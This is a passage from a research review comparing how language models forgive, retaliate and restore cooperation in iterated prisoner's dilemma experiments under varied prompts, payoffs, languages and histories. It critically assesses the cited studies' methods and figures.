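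## What changes a model's willingness to forgive

The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. Pal and colleagues repeated their one-round questions under 24 variations: nine sentences added to the prompt one at a time, four stopping probabilities and eleven sets of payoffs. They asked about each situation separately, so they could tell whether a variation changed forgiveness, remorse or deadlock breaking.

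### One added sentence

The three numbers in each cell below are how many times out of 50 a model cooperated after being exploited (forgiveness), after exploiting the other player (remorse) and after mutual defection (deadlock breaking).

| Added sentence | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0 / 50 / 50 | 0 / 1 / 21 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 27 / 50 | 13 / 49 / 28 |
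| **"Play like a pro"** | 0 / 5 / 50 | 0 / 9 / 16 | 0 / 0 / 6 | 0 / 18 / 49 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| **"Maximize your own number of points"** | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 16 / 38 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| **"Think about winning"** | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 2 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 7 / 19 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| **"Try to get more points than the other agent"** | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 1 |
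| **"Exploit the other agent…"** | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| **"Accumulate many points, but do not exploit"** | 50 / 50 / 50 | 2 / 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 / 50 | 30 / 50 / 50 | 4 / 50 / 50 |
| **"Maximize your points, keep in mind the other's welfare"** | 0 / 50 / 50 | 40 / 50 / 50 | 26 / 50 / 50 | 0 / 50 / 50 | 0 / 41 / 50 |
| **"Think about fair outcomes"** | 0 / 50 / 50 | 48 / 50 / 50 | 3 / 50 / 50 | 1 / 50 / 50 | 0 / 49 / 50 |
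| **"Be a saint"** | 50 / 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 / 50 | 0 / 49 / 50 |

The instruction to exploit made all five models defect persistently, though GPT-5 (7 times out of 50) and Llama (11 times) sometimes cooperated in the opening round. The instruction "Be a saint" made four of the models cooperate in every situation.

Every model always broke deadlocks under all four cooperative sentences. Remorse was also at or near 100 per cent, except that Llama's fell to 82 per cent with the sentence about the other player's welfare. Forgiveness varied much more. With "Think about fair outcomes", Gemini forgave 48 times out of 50, GPT-5 once and Claude never. Retaliating can be a reasonable reading of fairness, since if the victim retaliates once when the offender has returned to cooperating, both players get 5 points over the two rounds.

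Llama's behavior is harder to explain. It was the only model that forgave without any added sentence, yet each of the nine sentences made it forgive less, and with "Be a saint" it never forgave.

A considerate instruction can slow the return to cooperation. By the earlier recovery-time equations, two GPT-5 players recover from one exploitation in about 3.2 rounds without an added sentence. With the sentence about the other player's welfare, GPT-5 plays exactly like Forgiver, and two such players never recover. Two Llama players would need about 50 rounds under "Be a saint", compared with 3.9 without it. "Play like a pro" cut Claude's remorse from 50 to 5, which changed its strategy from Forgiver to something close to win-stay lose-shift, which recovers in about two rounds. The same sentence changed Llama's strategy to grim trigger, which never recovers.

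The instruction "Maximize your own number of points" repeated a goal already in the prompt, which said that the final reward was the total number of points. Yet adding it made Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o open with defection every time. Opening with defection isn't obviously the best way to earn points over several rounds, and GPT-5 and Llama still opened with cooperation. Payne and Alloui-Cros also asked their models to maximise their total score, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini sustained mutual cooperation at moderate stopping probabilities. Those were different models, though, and they wrote out their reasoning before each move.

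### The chance that the game ends

The original prompt specified only that the interaction would last several rounds. Pal and colleagues added a line giving the probability that the interaction would end after each round. A higher probability means fewer expected rounds in which to benefit from restored cooperation, so a player should be less willing to make amends or break a deadlock.

| Remorse / deadlock breaking, out of 50 | No figure given | 1% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
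|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 1 / 21 | 3 / 24 | 0 / 32 | 0 / 10 | 0 / 6 |
| **GPT-4o** | 0 / 0 | 0 / 17 | 0 / 17 | 0 / 30 | 0 / 13 |
| **GPT-5** | 27 / 50 | 43 / 50 | 42 / 49 | 39 / 50 | 9 / 32 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 49 / 28 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

No model forgave in the narrow sense at any of these probabilities, not even Llama.

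Claude did not adjust to the stopping probability, and GPT-5 adjusted in the expected direction only when the probability reached 50 per cent. Until then, GPT-5 broke almost every deadlock. At 50 per cent, its deadlock-breaking rate fell to 64 per cent and its remorse to 18 per cent. That rate is still too high for a game that lasts two rounds on average. The limit on deadlock breaking, 2 − 1/δ, is zero at δ = 1/2, so a persistent defector would still gain by exploiting GPT-5.

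For Llama, mentioning a stopping probability mattered more than its size. Adding a 1 per cent chance of stopping cut Llama's forgiveness from 13 to 0, its remorse from 49 to 0 and its deadlock breaking from 28 to 0, even though such a small chance leaves plenty of time to repair a breakdown. The extra line may have made the prompt look more like a textbook problem, where grim trigger is a standard answer, but the experiment doesn't test this.

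The figures for Gemini and GPT-4o are less reliable because the paper's supplement gives two sets that disagree. For example, at a stopping probability of 1 per cent, GPT-4o broke 17 of 50 deadlocks (34 per cent) in the table of counts, but 82 per cent in the table of inferred strategies. Neither set shows a steady trend for GPT-4o. In both sets, Gemini was least willing to break a deadlock when the stopping probability was 50 per cent.

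### The cost of cooperating

In a third set of questions, players got 10 points each for mutual cooperation, and a lone cooperator got 0. Defecting always earned *x* points more than cooperating would have, so a lone defector got 10 + *x* and mutual defectors got *x* each. Pal and colleagues tried every whole-number value of *x* from 0 to 10. At *x* = 10, players get as much from mutual defection as from mutual cooperation, so they gain nothing by restoring cooperation.

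| Deadlocks broken, out of 50 | *x* = 1 | *x* = 3 | *x* = 5 | *x* = 7 | *x* = 9 | *x* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 36 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **GPT-4o** | 47 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **GPT-5** | 49 | 48 | 37 | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 48 | 50 | 43 | 36 | 19 | 13 |

Most of the models became less willing to break a deadlock as the cost rose, which makes sense. An attempt costs *x* points in the first round. If the opponent plays tit-for-tat, it then gains 10 − *x* points in every later round. The attempt pays off only if

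δ ≥ *x*/10.

At *x* = 9, then, there has to be at least a 90 per cent chance of another round, even if the opponent is certain to respond. GPT-5's gradual decline fits this calculation reasonably well. Claude kept playing Forgiver up to *x* = 9, although once *x* is above 5, a persistent defector averages more against Forgiver (5 + *x* points a round) than the 10 points it would get by cooperating. At *x* = 10 Claude stopped breaking deadlocks, which turned its strategy into tit-for-tat.

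GPT-5 also made amends less often as *x* increased, from 32 times out of 50 at *x* = 1 to 11 at *x* = 9. Claude always made amends, however much it had to give up. Llama usually did, and Gemini and GPT-4o hardly ever did.

Between *x* = 1 and *x* = 9, only Llama forgave, and it did so in no sensible pattern. It forgave 43 times at *x* = 1, 13 at *x* = 2, 30 at *x* = 3, 5 at *x* = 5 and 22 at *x* = 8. At *x* = 10, where forgiving achieves nothing, it forgave 47 times. This could be because its two possible answers were nearly tied, as in the baseline.

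### Larger payoffs and other languages

Multiplying every payoff by the same number changes none of these calculations. A player who cares only about points should therefore respond to a defection the same way whether the stakes are large or small. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large in 1,800 matches of ten rounds. The payoffs were penalties, so lower was better. Each player received 2 for mutual cooperation and 6 for mutual defection; if only one defected, the defector received 0 and the cooperator 10. The researchers multiplied the penalties by 0.1, 1 or 10 and wrote the prompts in five languages.

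The results cover which strategies the models seemed to use, not how often they forgave. As the multiplier rose from 0.1 to 10, the share of always defect fell from about 39 to 18 per cent. Always cooperate and win-stay lose-shift became more common, while tit-for-tat changed little. GPT-4o's strategies changed the most, and Mistral Large's barely changed.

If these labels are right, deadlock breaking was probably the response to defection that changed most. A player that switches from always defect to win-stay lose-shift starts to sustain mutual cooperation and to break deadlocks, but its p_CD and p_DC stay at zero. A switch to always cooperate would raise p_CD, p_DC and the rate of deadlock breaking.

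However, the labels come from a classifier with several weaknesses. Huynh and colleagues generated 10,000 artificial matches in which one of four strategies (always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat or win-stay lose-shift) played a random opponent, sometimes with 5 per cent of moves reversed. They trained a neural network to recognise the strategy from the sequence of moves, and it was right about 98 per cent of the time on artificial matches. They then applied it to the models' matches, used fixed rules for some unclear cases, and kept the 81 per cent of records they could label with high confidence.

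The network can assign only those four labels, so a model that plays grim trigger, generous tit-for-tat or Forgiver gets whichever label fits best. The method therefore can't identify the strategies that differ most in how they forgive. High accuracy on artificial matches doesn't solve this problem, because those matches contained only the four strategies.

A more serious problem is that some matches contain no defections. Two players who cooperate for ten rounds could be using always cooperate, tit-for-tat or win-stay lose-shift. About a quarter of the high-confidence records fit more than one strategy, and the researchers counted each of these once for every strategy it fitted. The share of win-stay lose-shift can therefore rise when more matches are fully cooperative, even if no model responds differently to defection. Huynh and colleagues report that dividing these records differently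 changes the overall shares by only a few percentage points, but that doesn't show what the players would have done after a defection. The researchers also assigned each player a cooperative or selfish personality, so some of the defection presumably came from the prompt.

The same doubts apply to the differences between languages. Win-stay lose-shift accounted for 18 per cent of the labels in Arabic and 29 per cent in French. In a second experiment with three small open models (Qwen3 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B), matches lasted 30 rounds, which gave the models more chances to respond to a defection. Always defect made up 34 per cent of the labels in Arabic but less than 10 per cent in Vietnamese, while tit-for-tat stayed between 40 and 45 per cent in all five languages. Language may therefore have more effect on whether a model cooperates at all than on whether it copies its opponent.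 These models cooperated more when the multiplier was 1 or 10 than when it was 100 or 1,000.

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same group, describes a similar experiment in English and Vietnamese. It needs careful reading because it treats the same numbers as rewards, which would make the option it calls defection actually cooperation. The labels are correct if the numbers are penalties, as the 2026 paper describes them.

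### Telling a model that the other player makes mistakes

Fudenberg and colleagues found that people are more lenient when a defection might have been an accident. Akata and colleagues based a version of their GPT-4 experiment on that study. The opponent was again the program that defects in round one and then always cooperates, but this time they told GPT-4 that the other player could sometimes make mistakes. GPT-4 started cooperating again in round three, whereas it had defected until the end without this information.

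The information changed GPT-4's remorse more clearly than its forgiveness. GPT-4 still retaliated in round two, after the program exploited it. The program cooperated in that round, so GPT-4's return to cooperation in round three counts as remorse (p_DC). Many people in Fudenberg and colleagues' experiment didn't retaliate against a first defection.

Nobody reversed any moves in GPT-4's match, so it tested only the effect of believing that mistakes were possible. Willis and colleagues did reverse moves, but the models in their study had written their strategies beforehand and couldn't adapt during the match. Researchers could test forgiveness more directly by reversing one move in a live match between two copies of a model and counting the rounds until both cooperated again. Judging by the answers that Pal and colleagues collected with two rounds of history, Llama 3.3 70B would recover fastest,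 GPT-5 more slowly and the other three models not at all. Running the test with and without a warning about mistakes would show how much a model's forgiveness depends on knowing that a defection could be a mistake.

### How much of the history a model sees

Showing a model more of the past can make it less forgiving. Pal and colleagues gave models descriptions of the previous two rounds. In one situation, the other player had exploited the model two rounds ago, and both had cooperated in the last round. Claude Sonnet 4 defected all 50 times, while the other four models each cooperated at least 43 times. Claude would rarely reach this situation by itself, because it always retaliates immediately, but a mistake could put it there.

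If a longer history prolongs a conflict, deleting part of that history might help end the conflict. Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues tested this in *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* with GPT-4o mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played 20 rounds against a program that always defected. From round 14, the researchers removed the opponent's defections from the history, cut the history to the last three or seven rounds, or left it unchanged as a control. In half of the runs, the models saw no history at any point.

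The control group doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that deleting the evidence of defection makes the collapse in cooperation worse. Cooperation fell after round 14 in every group, by 5.4 percentage points with the history untouched, 5.1 with the defections removed, 4.4 with three rounds left and 7.0 with seven. Among the models that could see the history, it fell less when the defections were removed (4.2 points) than in the control (10.0 points).

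Even that difference may be due to chance, since differences of about 5 points can evidently arise without any real cause. Among the models that saw no history, cooperation fell by 6.0 points in the group whose defections were "removed" and by 0.7 points in the control group, although there was nothing to remove.

Monoli and colleagues define forgiveness as the chance of cooperating after a defection, and report 8.3 per cent before round 14 and 7.1 per cent after it. Judging by the number of cases, they count the model's own defections. Since the opponent always defected, this rate measures deadlock breaking. Narrow forgiveness would then be the rate at which a model cooperated again after cooperating, which was 60 per cent before round 14 and 71 per cent after it. But those averages include models that saw no history and couldn't know they had been exploited. The models that saw the history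 all cooperated in the first round, and after the opponent's first defection only 4 per cent of those in the control group cooperated, while none did in the group that would later have its defections removed.

In some runs, the models also wrote reflections that stayed in later prompts. Cooperation fell by 8.3 points in these runs and by 2.7 in the others. Monoli and colleagues argue that a model's written reasons for defecting keep it defecting after the evidence has been deleted. This is plausible, but the gap was about as large in the control group, where the evidence wasn't deleted. Cooperating less is also the right response to an opponent that never cooperates. A better test of whether deleting history helps would use an opponent that is willing to cooperate again.

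### Apologies and broken promises

In *From Apology to Action*, an apology restored cooperation between copies of some models, but the apology came with compensation, which may have mattered more than the words.

Broken promises have a less certain effect. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 play ten-round games in groups of five. The players announced what they would do, chose their moves, and then rated their trust in each other from 1 to 5. In a game about paying into a shared pot, groups of Claude players broke at least 97 per cent of their announcements in the first round but 8 per cent in the last, and their average trust rose from 1.00 to 4.19. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, GPT-5.2 players broke nearly all of their announcements throughout, and their trust stayed between about 1.0 and 1.2.

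Trust can evidently recover from early broken promises if players start keeping their word. But a player might report a high trust score and still defect. A broken promise can also be cooperative. In the restaurant game, Llama 4 players usually announced that they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, which was the cooperative choice.

### Compliance or inconsistency

If one sentence can turn Forgiver into always defect, it is misleading to call Forgiver "Claude's strategy" without specifying the prompt. One objection is that the models were following instructions, just as a person who agrees to exploit an opponent will stop forgiving without being inconsistent. Pal and colleagues told the models in every prompt to follow specified goals, so a model that still played Forgiver after an instruction to exploit would have failed at the task.

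This answer works well for sentences that call for exploitation or saintliness, but less well for changes that nobody asked for. Llama became completely unforgiving when the prompt mentioned a 1 per cent chance of stopping, and it forgave less when instructed to be a saint than when given no instruction. Its forgiveness also rose and fell erratically as the cost of cooperating increased.

The other four models retaliated much more consistently. Pal and colleagues tested 19 versions of a prisoner's dilemma prompt with one round of history and no cooperative sentence. Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and GPT-5 gave a total of 3,800 answers after being exploited, and never cooperated. Many of these answers are near-repeats because three of the models ran at temperature zero, but agreement across 19 different prompts is still fairly strong evidence that the models retaliate by default. A user can easily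 override this default, since a request not to exploit the other player was enough to make Claude and GPT-4o forgive every time.
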